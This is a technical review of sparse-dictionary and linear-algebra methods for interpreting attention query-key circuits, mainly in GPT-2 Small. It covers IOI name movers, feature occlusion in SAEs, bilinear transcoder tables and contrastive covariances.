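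To change "Mary" to "Anna" in the activation, one subtracts the vector for "Mary" and adds the vector for "Anna". The vectors came from 20,000 sentences, and the test sentences used a separate set of templates and names. GPT-2 Small ranked the right name above the wrong one in about 99% of the test sentences, but its top prediction was correct in only about 91% because it sometimes ranked a third word first.

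The supervised vectors also allow an attention score to be split into pairs. If the query is approximately a sum of vectors $v_a$ and the key a sum of vectors $u_b$, then, with the means included as one more vector on each side,

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{64}} \approx \sum_{a,b} \frac{v_a \cdot u_b}{\sqrt{64}}$$

For the name mover 10.0, most pairs were close to zero. The exceptions were the subject's name in the query with the subject's name in the key at the first "John", order with order at both names, and the object's name with itself at "Mary". The last pair was negative. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this head reduces its attention to both names and relies on order to choose between them. They traced the object's name in the query to the earlier name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which have already copied "Mary" to the last position. Those two heads did not inhibit "Mary" in this way.

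This evidence about how query-side and key-side features differ needs careful interpretation, because the pairs have the same labels on both sides but the labels describe the whole sentence. The key at the first "John" can only contain "this token is John", since the name's repetition comes later, while the query contains "John is the repeated name". As in induction, the query and key contain different facts about the same word.

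### How the trained dictionaries performed

Makelov and colleagues compared the supervised dictionary with two kinds of SAE. They trained task SAEs with 1,024 latents each on IOI sentences only, and full-distribution SAEs with 8,192 latents each on 250 million activations from web text. Most full-distribution SAEs had an L0 between 2 and 12 and recovered 40% to 90% of the loss. The baseline for loss recovered replaces activations with their average instead of zeros, which makes the measure stricter than the one reported for other dictionaries.

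The first test replaced activations throughout a stage of the circuit with their reconstructions and measured how much of the margin between the two names remained. A companion test removed the reconstructions from the activations and checked whether the margin fell as far as it did when only the average activation was left. The task SAEs did clearly, though not disastrously, worse than the supervised dictionary, and the full-distribution SAEs did worse still. At most individual sites, a task SAE kept more than 80% of the margin with fewer than 25 active latents.

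The researchers then tested whether changing a few latents could change one attribute. They used a greedy search to choose which latents to remove and add, and compared the model's resulting prediction with its prediction when they inserted the activation from a sentence that differed in that attribute. Supervised edits, which swap one vector for another, matched the latter prediction more than 80% of the time. Task SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, with up to six changes. They failed to edit the subject's name in the name movers' queries. Full-distribution SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and these edits sometimes replaced almost the entire reconstruction.

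As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. These did much worse than ordinary task SAEs on the editing test, but about as well as the full-distribution SAEs. So on this task, dictionaries trained on the queries, keys and values of ordinary text offered no more control than random directions in an SAE trained on the task. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively and thought much better ones might be possible.

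The SAEs did better on the third test, which measured how well each latent's activity matched a description such as "the indirect object is Mary". The test used the $F_1$ score, which is high only if the latent is active on most sentences that fit the description and on few others. Many latents from both kinds of SAE had good descriptions, so a dictionary can contain many interpretable latents and still be a poor tool for editing. Keeping only the task-SAE latents with an $F_1$ of at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's performance.

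The descriptions also differed between the name movers' keys and values. Latents in the values mostly stood for particular names, while those in the keys stood for a name's position (first or second in the sentence) or for a name together with its position. This fits the circuit, in which position determines where the head attends and the head then copies the name. Farrell's key dictionary for 9.9 also contained position latents, alongside the one for first names.

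This is the best evidence in these experiments that scoring and moving use different features. It is weaker evidence for training separate dictionaries, because a residual-stream SAE with latents for both names and places might account for the two sets equally well.

### Features hidden by larger ones

The queries of the name mover 10.0 at the last position contain all three attributes, so they are a useful test of what an SAE leaves out. Removing either the subject's name or the object's name from these queries changes the margin, which averages about 3.3, by about 0.5, so the head uses both names to a similar extent. But Makelov and colleagues found that task SAEs had a latent for almost every object name and for very few subject names.

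They first checked whether the training settings were the cause. They used 100,000 sentences, up to 8,192 latents, sparsity penalties spanning a factor of 100, and up to 6,000 passes through the data. The dictionaries often had as many latents for object names as the data set had names (216), but never more than 22 for subject names, even with an $F_1$ threshold of only 0.5.

The supervised vectors for object names were slightly longer than those for subject names, which suggested why the SAEs had trouble finding the subject names. When the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the object vectors from the queries, the SAEs found more and more of the subject names. The result was similar on a toy data set in which each point was the sum of two random vectors, one scaled to the average length of the object vectors and the other to that of the subject vectors. The SAEs easily found the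 longer vectors but had trouble with the shorter ones. This effect, which the researchers call feature occlusion, faded when they accepted latents with a lower $F_1$.

A simplified calculation shows how a small difference in length can matter so much. Suppose one latent has to represent a vector of length $n$, at right angles to everything else. At activity $f$ the loss is $(n - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = n - \lambda/2$. Compared with leaving the vector out, this saves

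$$n^2 - \left[\left(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + \lambda\left(n - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)\right] = \left(n - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1.6$, representing a vector of length 1.2 reduces the loss by 0.16, while representing one of length 1.0 reduces it by 0.04, so a 20% difference in length becomes a fourfold difference in benefit. The calculation does not explain why occlusion persisted at low penalties, where the two benefits are closer. TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents instead of penalizing their activity, might also behave differently.

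Occlusion is a particular problem in head space because a change of basis that preserves every score can still lengthen the subject vectors relative to the object vectors. So two models that compute the same function could, in principle, have query dictionaries that represent different names. A feature's absence from a query dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the head does not use it.

SAEs trained on the same queries also had the opposite fault. The order of the two names has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small subset of sentences with no obvious common meaning. The splits were more similar across random seeds and data sets than chance would produce, so they are not simply overfitting. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the splitting with points drawn from two overlapping clusters. An SAE with 1,000 randomly chosen latents had a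 lower loss than the natural solution, one latent per cluster, at every penalty they tried. Many query latents can thus represent a single binary feature, so the number of latents is a bad measure of how many features a head reads.

### Residual-stream dictionaries on the same task

Training an SAE for every query, key and value takes a lot of compute, and each SAE may need its own settings. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) avoided this by using existing residual-stream SAEs to describe the outputs of individual heads. They argue that each head adds its output to the residual stream, so a good residual-stream SAE must already represent any important direction that a head writes.

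Their method first runs the residual-stream SAE to find the active latents. It takes the dot product of each active latent's direction with the head's output and keeps those whose dot product is at least the average. It then uses least squares to fit the coefficients that best reconstruct the output from those latents. The SAE's activations only determine which latents are candidates, so the fit is more flexible than ordinary SAE reconstruction.

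On IOI in GPT-2 Small, Venhoff and colleagues repeated the first two tests with public SAEs of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. A supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both halves of the first test and succeeded in more than 90% of edits, and both SAEs did worse. Even 16 changes did little to edit the subject or the order of the names, though the larger SAE made some progress with the indirect object. Venhoff and colleagues call these results comparable to those of Makelov and colleagues, except that editing the subject sometimes changed the model's prediction to a common word such as "the", probably because the two groups edited different parts of the circuit.

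This comparison does not show that a residual-stream SAE is as good as a set of dictionaries for queries, keys and values. SAGE applies its SAEs to what earlier heads write, not to the queries and keys that later heads compute from it, and it selects its sites automatically. The results also agree mainly in that both kinds of dictionary, when trained on general text, were poor at editing names and their order, and they may have failed for different reasons.

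The failure may depend on the size and training of the SAE. Venhoff and colleagues used an induction task in Gemma-2 2B, a much larger model. For one group of edits, the success rate rose from 0% with no changes to between 40% and 50% with 16 changes. With two changes, it was 25% using an SAE with about 65,000 latents and around 5% using one with about 16,000.

A more direct test would project the latents of a residual-stream SAE through $W_Q$ or $W_K$ and compare the result with an SAE trained on the same head's queries or keys, with the same number of active latents. Neither Farrell nor Makelov and colleagues did this. Their experiments show that head-space dictionaries contain recognisable features, but cannot show that the residual-stream dictionary lacked them.

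### One dictionary for queries and keys

More recent work in larger models has used these dictionaries mainly as tools. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers a model's output using a separate SAE trained on the queries of each head, on the grounds that different heads capture different aspects of the input. *S3-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains TopK SAEs on keys in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, and uses the same SAEs to encode queries.

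Their aim was to answer questions about long documents without keeping every key and value in GPU memory. The system reads the document in chunks, encodes the keys, and records in an index which latents were active at each position. It then discards the keys. When a question arrives, the system encodes its queries and gives each position $t$ in the document a score, summed over a few chosen layers:

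$$S(t) = \sum_{m\ \text{active in both}} w_m \cdot \mathrm{IDF}(m)$$

Here $w_m$ is the latent's activity in the query, and IDF is a weight that is larger for rare latents. The highest-scoring passages go back to the model as a shortened document.

On nine LongBench data sets, which test question answering and summarisation, Ma and colleagues compared this with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method:

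| Model | Shared latents only | BM25 | Combined | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.60 | 24.25 | 24.87 | 25.01 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.50 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 18.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.60 | 22.72 | 23.24 | 23.40 |

Shared latents alone did worse than keyword matching (BM25) in all three models. The combined system did nearly as well as the full document, but it also always kept the beginning and end of the text, so its lead over BM25 in two of the models may not be due entirely to the latents. On the HotpotQA data set, the passages chosen by shared latents contained the answer 78% of the time, compared with 77% for BM25 and 84% for the combination, so the latents do seem to add some information that keywords lack.

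Using a shared dictionary means assuming that a query and a key with a high attention score activate the same latents. This is reasonable for an induction head, because one direction could represent both the query "I am D" and the key "I follow D". The dictionary would then have one latent for two facts that the model represents.

The assumption is less safe for other heads. The name mover 10.0 avoids attending to "John" because the subject's name in the query interacts negatively with the subject's name in the key. Two vectors with a negative dot product tend to activate different latents, so the index treats a token that the head avoids like one unrelated to the query. The score $S(t)$ also has no term for the distance between two tokens, although these models' rotary position embeddings make attention depend on that distance.

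The arbitrary choice of basis can also alter which latents a query and key have in common. An SAE trained on keys can in fact be used without encoding the query at all. If $k_t \approx b_d + \sum_m f_m(k_t)\, d_m$, then

$$q \cdot k_t \approx q \cdot b_d + \sum_m f_m(k_t)\,(q \cdot d_m)$$

The first term is the same for every position and cancels in the softmax. Each remaining term is one latent's contribution to the score, positive or negative, and for a given code it does not depend on the basis. Computing these contributions requires the activities of the key latents as well as their identities, which would make the index larger. The main experiments by Ma and colleagues compare retrieval methods, so they do not directly measure how much accuracy is lost by sharing the dictionary.

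### What squared error rewards

Squared error rewards a dictionary for representing whatever varies in head space, whether or not the head's attention depends on it. Farrell's key dictionary for the induction head used 92 latents on an average token, but one of them was nearly sufficient for the Dursley prediction. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that, in the Pythia heads it examines, one to four directions computed from the weights are typically enough to reconstruct a token's relative attention. The occlusion experiments showed the opposite problem, with the SAE leaving out names that measurably affected the model's answer.

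The other 91 latents in Farrell's example may still be useful, because the queries of other tokens may depend on them. An experiment on a single prompt can't distinguish latents that matter for other queries from latents that matter for none. That would require removing each latent from the keys and measuring the change in attention over all the queries that are compared with those keys in ordinary text.

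Squared error is easier to justify for values than for queries and keys, because values reach the head's output without passing through the softmax. But when an SAE is trained on all values, errors on tokens that receive almost no attention count as much as errors on tokens that receive a lot.

Farrell proposed changing the training objective for queries and keys to the accuracy of the attention scores or the attention pattern, but did not have time to try it during the sprint.

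## Dictionaries trained to reproduce the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made the change that Farrell proposed. They trained sparse dictionaries for queries and keys to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the query and key vectors themselves. They worked on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small during a research mentoring programme, and they describe the work as preliminary.

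They objected to ordinary SAEs for two reasons. First, one SAE on queries and another on keys can show which concepts a layer's attention uses, but not which key latents matter to which query latents. Second, SAEs use latents to represent variation that the softmax removes. Some of that variation is information that the residual stream carries for later layers. It reaches the queries and keys unless every head in the layer happens to erase it.

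### Training on the pattern

The method uses two transcoders per layer, one for queries and one for keys. Both take the normalised residual stream as input, and each predicts the vectors of all 12 heads at once, or $12 \times 64 = 768$ numbers. If $f^Q_a(x_i)$ is the activity of query latent $a$ at position $i$, the reconstructed query of head $h$ is

$$\hat q_i^h = b^{Q,h} + \sum_a f^Q_a(x_i)\, d_a^{Q,h}$$

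and the keys have the same form. Each latent has one encoder direction in the residual stream and a decoder direction in each of the 12 head spaces. Several heads can therefore share a latent, and a layer needs two dictionaries instead of 24. Wynroe and Sharkey treat the encoder directions as the query-side and key-side features.

Write $A(q, k)$ for the pattern that a set of queries and keys produces, and $D$ for the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The training loss is then

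$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(A(q,k), A(\hat q,\hat k)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(A(q,k), A(q,\hat k)\big) + \beta\, D\big(A(q,k), A(\hat q,k)\big) + \lambda \Big(\sum_a \sqrt{f^Q_a} + \sum_b \sqrt{f^K_b}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. No term measures the distance between a query and its reconstruction.

In the earlier case of two tokens with scores of 8 and 0, a reconstruction that makes the second score too high by 2 gives a divergence of about 0.0015. If the true scores are 1 and 0, the same error gives a divergence of about 0.46, some 300 times as much. The squared error on the scores is 4 in both cases.

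The second and third terms each pair one reconstruction with the model's original queries or keys. They stop the transcoders from learning the queries and keys in a changed basis, which would leave the attention pattern the same, and they make early training more stable. When a commenter asked how much these terms mattered, the authors replied that they had no clean comparison, but that runs without the terms still converged, more slowly and with slightly worse reconstructions.

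The last term penalises the square root of each activity. One latent at strength 4 adds 2 to the penalty, while four latents at strength 1 add 4, so the penalty favours a few strong latents. The ordinary penalty on the sum of activities would be 4 in both cases. The slope of the square root also grows without limit near zero, so the penalty pushes weak latents towards zero most strongly and may switch some of them off permanently.

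### Pruning the table of pairs

Training on the pattern deals with irrelevant variation, but it does not show which latents interact. To find out, Wynroe and Sharkey multiply the two decoders together. With the division by $\sqrt{64}$ included, this gives a table

$$T_{abh} = \frac{d_a^{Q,h} \cdot d_b^{K,h}}{\sqrt{64}}$$

whose entries state how much query latent $a$ and key latent $b$ add to the score of head $h$ when both are active at strength one. With 2,400 latents on each side, the table has $2{,}400 \times 2{,}400 \times 12$ entries, or about 69 million. (The post writes the last factor as the head dimension, but only the number of heads gives this total.)

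The largest entries in the table are not necessarily the most important, because a pair's contribution to the score also depends on how strongly its latents are active. A pair with an entry of 0.2 and typical activities of 5 and 4 adds 4 to the score, while a pair with an entry of 2 and activities of 0.5 each adds only 0.5. The table also doesn't show whether two latents ever occur in the same text, with the key latent at or before the query latent's position. If they never do, their directions can overlap in head space without hurting the model's predictions, which produces a large entry that never affects a score.

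Wynroe and Sharkey therefore train a mask $m_{abh}$, which starts at one for every entry. The score becomes

$$\hat s_{ij}^h = \sum_{a,b} f^Q_a(x_i)\; m_{abh} T_{abh}\; f^K_b(x_j) \;+\; \sum_b \frac{b^{Q,h} \cdot d_b^{K,h}}{\sqrt{64}}\, f^K_b(x_j)$$

and the mask minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = D\big(A(q,k), \mathrm{softmax}(\hat s)\big) + \mu \sum_{a,b,h} \sqrt{|m_{abh}|}$$

A pair that never occurs in the right order has no effect on the first term, so the penalty can remove it. The same is true of pairs that only change scores too low to noticeably affect the attention pattern.

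The second sum in the score formula comes from the query transcoder's bias. The post mentions it only in a footnote, and a commenter asked what it was for. It is probably there because the softmax cancels the key transcoder's bias but not the query transcoder's, just as with the model's own biases.

The surviving entries explain the scores from which the attention pattern is computed, but not the pattern itself. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note this limit in their own breakdown of scores by feature pairs. A token's attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens, so explaining it may require knowing why the head did not attend elsewhere. The mask takes this dependence into account when it selects pairs, but the list of pairs does not show it.

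### Results on three layers of GPT-2 Small

In each transcoder, between 14 and 20 latents were active on an average token. Most of the 2,400 latents died during training:

| Layer | Live query latents | Live key latents | Table entries between live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 0.91 million |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 0.48 million |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1.51 million |

The mask removed more than 99.9% of the 69 million entries and left between 25,000 and 51,000. That percentage exaggerates the pruning, since removing an entry with a dead latent has no effect. Wynroe and Sharkey say that 80% to 90% of the entries between live latents could be removed. Their other figures imply 89% to 98%, perhaps because the numbers come from different runs. The remaining entries amount to roughly 2,000 to 4,000 pairs per head, which is a lot for a person to read.

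To test the reconstruction, they ran the model with it in place of the true attention pattern. They measured the increase in cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, and compared both with the effect of setting the pattern to zero. The reconstruction recovered almost all of the performance. They concede that the baseline is weak, because zeroing the pattern harms the model less than removing other components does. The test also leaves the values intact, so it only measures errors in where the heads attend.

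The reconstructed patterns looked close to the originals, with small discrepancies where a head spreads its attention over many tokens. We would expect these discrepancies, because when twenty tokens have similar scores, a small error in any one score changes the pattern.

### What the latents and pairs contain

As a test on known behaviour, Wynroe and Sharkey examined heads 10.0 and 10.7 from the indirect object identification circuit. Head 10.0 is a name mover, and head 10.7 is a copy-suppression head, which attends to a name and lowers its probability. The same pair of latents was the most active for both heads. The key latent was active on names, most strongly on the last token of multi-token names. The query latent was active on prepositions and conjunctions, such as the "to" in "gave a drink to".

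Two heads with opposite effects thus attend to names largely for the same reason, so the difference between them must lie mainly in their OV maps. This is evidence that a pair of query and key latents doesn't determine what a head does with the token it attends to. The values needn't contain different features, however, because both heads could read the same name from the residual stream and write it with opposite signs.

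Other query latents also interacted strongly with the same key latent, including one that was active on titles that a name should follow. Head 10.0 attended to names more strongly with some of these query latents than with others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that moving names may be several tasks that the model divides among its heads, which might explain why GPT-2 Small has so many apparently redundant name movers. They could not test this fully with their table, because it covers one layer and two of the three main name movers are in layer 9.

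Like the key latent for first names that Farrell found in head 9.9, this latent does not explain why a head attends more to "Mary" than to "John", unless it activates more strongly on one of the names.

Wynroe and Sharkey sampled pairs of query and key latents at random in layer 10. In one pair, related to social media, the query latent was active on prompts to sign up, follow or subscribe, and the key latent was active on earlier text that indicated what there was to subscribe to. Another pair connected months with earlier numbers, which the model may use as a guess at the day that comes next. In both pairs, the query and key features are related but different, as in induction.

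Most of the sampled features seemed to make sense, but many features and pairs were very hard to interpret. Wynroe and Sharkey warn that judging a latent by its strongest examples often produces false positives, and that the risk is probably greater for pairs. They do not report testing whether deleting any of these pairs changed the model's output. Interpreting query-key pairs has also been difficult with dictionaries trained another way. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* describes similar tables for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, made from existing residual-stream SAEs, in which the QK connections were generally harder to interpret than the OV ones.

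It is also unclear how the latents represent position, which any head that attends by distance needs. One commenter worried that the transcoders would mix position with meaning, for example in a latent that is active on "the" only in the first hundred tokens. The commenter proposed measuring how much of each latent's variance position explains:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid p]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

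where $p$ is the position. If the two kinds of information are separate, the result should be close to either 0 or 1 for every latent. Another suggestion was to remove position from the dictionaries altogether and add a term for relative distance to the table. Wynroe and Sharkey report neither experiment.

### Dense query latents and the first token

The live latents were active much more often than those of residual-stream SAEs for the same layers, partly because so few latents were alive. If 14 to 20 query latents are active at once and only 144 to 270 are alive, the average live query latent must be active on 5% to 14% of tokens. The average live key latent is active on 3% to 8%. In a dictionary with 16,000 live latents and an L0 of 50, the average would be 0.3%.

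Wynroe and Sharkey worried that latents active this often would interfere with each other in an overcomplete dictionary. But the live latents do not form an overcomplete dictionary in the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, enough for even 524 encoder directions to all be at right angles. Interference is more of a concern within a single head, which has only 64 dimensions, unless each latent matters to only a few heads.

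The meaning of some of the densest query latents was not obvious from the text that activated them. The table showed that one of these latents had a key latent among its strongest partners that was active only on the special token at the start of the text. The pair affected several heads, so the query latent raises those heads' attention to the first token.

Attention heads often attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it can only be inactive by attending to a token that has little effect on its output. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracks how these "attention sinks" emerge during the training of three models with about a billion parameters or more, so the behaviour isn't limited to GPT-2 Small. If a head is inactive on most tokens, a query latent that signals this inactivity should be dense.

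Wynroe and Sharkey conclude that the sink may not be due to biases alone. Whether it is depends on how the query latent varies across tokens. A latent with the same strength on every token would be equivalent to a query bias. A latent that is active on most tokens and silent on the rest would work as a switch, and we could use it to tell when the head has something to look for.

### Does attention use only a few features?

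The most striking result is the small number of live latents. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that it may partly reflect how few features a layer's attention uses. The number stayed about the same across many runs with different learning rates and dictionary sizes, which usually affect it considerably. Combined, the two transcoders were still smaller and had a lower L0 than the best residual-stream SAEs for the same layers.

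A commenter asked for a comparison with ordinary SAEs trained on queries and keys. The authors replied that they had tried this briefly, in runs that were probably not well tuned, and had needed about 16,000 latents to get similarly good patterns. They took this as more evidence that much of the variation in head space is inherited from the residual stream and irrelevant to attention.

The two numbers in this comparison are not fully comparable, because between 144 and 524 of each transcoder's 2,400 latents survived, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 16,000 did. If 85% of those had died, as in many of Farrell's GPT-2 Small dictionaries, 2,400 would have been left, still several times more than the transcoders used. The comparison therefore supports the claim but doesn't establish the size of the effect.

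Poor training could also have killed useful latents. Wynroe and Sharkey did not use resampling, which restarts dead latents during training, and did not search the settings exhaustively. The square-root penalty may have contributed too. If all the runs shared these choices, agreement among the runs does not rule out the choices as the cause.

Another difficulty is that a dictionary with few latents can still represent many features. Farrell's induction head apparently handled arbitrary tokens by combining only 215 key latents. The loss is also averaged over ordinary text, so a feature that redirects a head's attention on one token in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to it, however important the feature is on that token. If a head attends to the first token most of the time, a dictionary that predicts when it does so already gets most of the pattern right.

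Wynroe and Sharkey do not report a baseline without sparsity, which would help in interpreting their result. The 144 live query latents in layer 2 span at most 144 of the 768 dimensions of that layer's queries, so an ordinary linear map of rank 144, trained on the same loss, might reproduce the pattern just as well. If it did, the result would show that attention depends on a small number of dimensions, but not that it uses a small number of sparse features.

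So the experiments support only the narrower claim that a few hundred latents per side can reproduce most of the average pattern in three layers of one small model. They are even weaker evidence that residual-stream SAEs have the wrong features, because an SAE that must reconstruct everything in the residual stream will be larger than a dictionary for one layer's attention, even if it contains every latent the attention needs. It would be fairer to train the same mask on a table of residual-stream latents and count how many it keeps.

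The difference between the query and key sides is harder to attribute to training alone, since both transcoders were the same size. Live key latents outnumbered live query latents in every layer, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.6. Wynroe and Sharkey don't explain why. One possible reason is the bias term in the score formula, which lets a key latent change the pattern by interacting with the query bias alone, while a query latent needs a key latent to interact with. Another is that each key takes part in the patterns of all later queries, so an error in a key can do more damage than an error in a query. Neither explanation has been tested yet.

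The size of the table grows with the square of the number of latents, so whether the method works in larger models depends on how many latents they need. With 16,000 latents per side, a 12-head layer would have about 3 billion entries, and a mask stored in four-byte numbers would take 12 gigabytes, not counting the optimiser's copies. Wynroe and Sharkey note that this could become a bottleneck. Removing dead latents before building the table would reduce the problem, in their case from 69 million entries to at most 1.5 million, but nobody knows how many latents would stay alive in a larger model.

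### Later work on query-key pairs

No one seems to have replicated the method. A commenter asked for the code but got no reply in the thread. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still write that researchers lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

The closest successor is an experiment at Anthropic, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, call QK diagonalization. They ask readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. They also train query and key encoders to reproduce a head's attention pattern, but each query latent interacts with only one key latent:

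$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_m f^Q_m(q_i)\, f^K_m(k_j)$$

This approach needs neither the table nor the mask. The loss is the squared error of the attention pattern, plus sparsity penalties on the activities of each side and on their product.

In almost every version, about 1,000 latents accounted for nearly all of the dictionary's effect, and all of them performed induction. Many were quite specific, such as those for surnames, for syllables in words that begin with C or K, or for words for directions. The other latents were dead or had negligible effects, however many there were. When Jermyn and colleagues trained on several heads at once without restricting the signs of the head weights, about half of the other latents raised the scores and half lowered them, so they cancelled out.

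The reconstructions were poor, which weakens this result as independent support for the idea that attention uses few features. Jermyn and colleagues had trouble getting the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping L0 well below the head dimension, and adding latents did not help. They suspect that no reasonable number of such simple pairs can reproduce the patterns, and have moved on to latents with several dimensions each. A dictionary's design can therefore lead it to use a small number of latents even when it misses much of what the head does.

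The one-to-one pairing may be part of the difficulty. Wynroe and Sharkey found several query latents that interact with the same key latent for names. A diagonal dictionary needs a separate copy of that key latent for each query latent.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights instead of the activations. Sharkey is also one of the authors, and they list his earlier work with Wynroe among the activation-based methods, which they say have been hard to apply to both attention layers and MLPs. They use a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and rotary position embeddings. For each layer, they split $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into subcomponents of rank one, which all the heads in the layer share:

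$$W_Q^h \approx \sum_c u_c^h\, v_c^T$$

Like a transcoder latent, a subcomponent has a vector $v_c$ that reads from the residual stream and a vector $u_c^h$ that writes to the query space of head $h$. The main differences are that its activity $v_c \cdot x$ can be negative and that the subcomponents, together with a small remainder, must add up to the model's actual weights. Training also has a different target, which is to keep the model's output the same when the method removes any combination of the subcomponents it marks as unimportant for a token, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

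The attention score again splits into pairs, and the rotation $R_\tau$ for distance $\tau$ adds position to the table:

$$s_{ij}^h = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\, \big(u_c^{h\,T} R_\tau\, u_{c'}^h\big)\, (v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

In layer 1, the largest query subcomponent was important on 96.7% of tokens and the largest key subcomponent on 99.8%. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the two interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones. When they removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that contained much of it. Removing other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect. Rotary embeddings allow a key subcomponent present on nearly every token to affect the pattern in this way.

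The same query subcomponent interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks that is important on 16% of tokens. Most heads in the layer use this pair to attend to earlier punctuation, at distances that differ by head. The query is again nearly constant, so only the key and the distance determine where the head attends. Dense query features therefore appear with another method in another model, which suggests that they are not just a result of poor training. This would also fit Wynroe and Sharkey's finding that more key latents than query latents are live.

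Another query subcomponent is highly active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but usually affects the attention pattern only if "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. This is because it has two main partners on the key side, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". A query feature can therefore be highly active at a position where it doesn't influence attention. The pairs are imprecise, and sometimes make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues examined only a few pairs in one layer in this detail, and say they have barely begun to study the model's attention.

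*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) factorises the combined query, key and value matrix of each layer in GPT-2 Small. The queries, keys and values share one set of units but have separate output directions. The shared units reproduce all three closely, with an activation-weighted reconstruction error below 4% in all 12 layers. Each attention score again becomes a sum over pairs of units. Although the units are shared, a given unit may still matter only to the queries, the keys or the values.

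## Query-key subspaces found without training a dictionary

An attention score is a bilinear function of two residual vectors, so linear algebra can split it into parts without any training. The main tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix $B$ as a sum of simple terms:

$$B = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T$$

The left singular vectors $u_k$ are orthonormal, as are the right singular vectors $v_k$. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive and ordered from largest to smallest.

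Lee and colleagues apply the SVD to statistics of the queries and keys that a head produces when one chosen property varies, while Franco and Crovella apply it to the QK form. Each term in both decompositions pairs a query-side direction with a key-side direction. Lee and colleagues have to specify the property in advance, whereas Franco and Crovella have to work out what their directions mean afterwards.

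### Isolating one property

Suppose that a head attends to items of whatever category a question asks about. For many queries $q$, Lee and colleagues take a key $k^+$ from a token that matches the query in this respect and a key $k^-$ from one that does not, and keep the tokens' other properties the same on average. The contrastive covariance is the difference

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{+T}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^{-T}]$$

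$\Delta C$ is a square matrix with one row for each dimension of the head space. Anything the two keys have in common cancels. The left singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the property's directions in the queries, and the right singular vectors give its directions in the keys. To estimate how many dimensions the property occupies, the researchers count how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to reach 99% of the total for all the singular values.

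For a two-dimensional example, let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and let $q = (z, 1)$, $k^+ = (z, 3)$ and $k^- = (-z, 3)$. Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The constant 3 disappears, and only the first coordinate of the query and the key remains. The diagonal of $\Delta C$ adds up to 2, which is also the difference between the matching score (4) and the mismatching score (2). This sum always equals the difference between the average scores, because the diagonal of $q k^T$ adds up to $q \cdot k$.

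The singular values do not measure this difference. If the keys stored $z$ in their second coordinate, so that $k^+ = (3, z)$ and $k^- = (3, -z)$, the only non-zero entry of $\Delta C$ would still be 2, but it would lie off the diagonal. The rank and singular value would not change, but matching would no longer raise the score on average. A contrastive covariance therefore shows that queries and keys contain related information, which the head may or may not use. A change of basis in head space can also alter the singular values, though not the rank or the diagonal sum.

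### A task with known variables

To check the method, Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on a task whose variables they had chosen themselves. The head sees 16 items, each a 32-dimensional vector that contains two hidden variables and one of ten labels. It also sees a selector, which contains the hidden variables of one item but not its label. The head has to attend to that item and output its label. The vectors are

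$$x_i = A_1 z_{1,i} + A_2 z_{2,i} + A_y e_{y_i} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_q = B_1 z_{1,i^*} + B_2 z_{2,i^*} + \text{noise}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are lists of $r_1$ and $r_2$ numbers, $e_{y_i}$ encodes the label and $i^*$ is the item to find. In one version the numbers are $+1$ or $-1$, and in another they come from a normal distribution.

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are random and independent of each other. Each coordinate of $z_1$ therefore has one direction in the items and an unrelated direction in the selector, and the head has to learn that the two represent the same thing. If the keys contain no label information, the contrastive covariance for $z_1$ works out as

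$$\Delta C_1 = W_Q B_1 \big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^T] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^T]\big) A_1^T W_K^T$$

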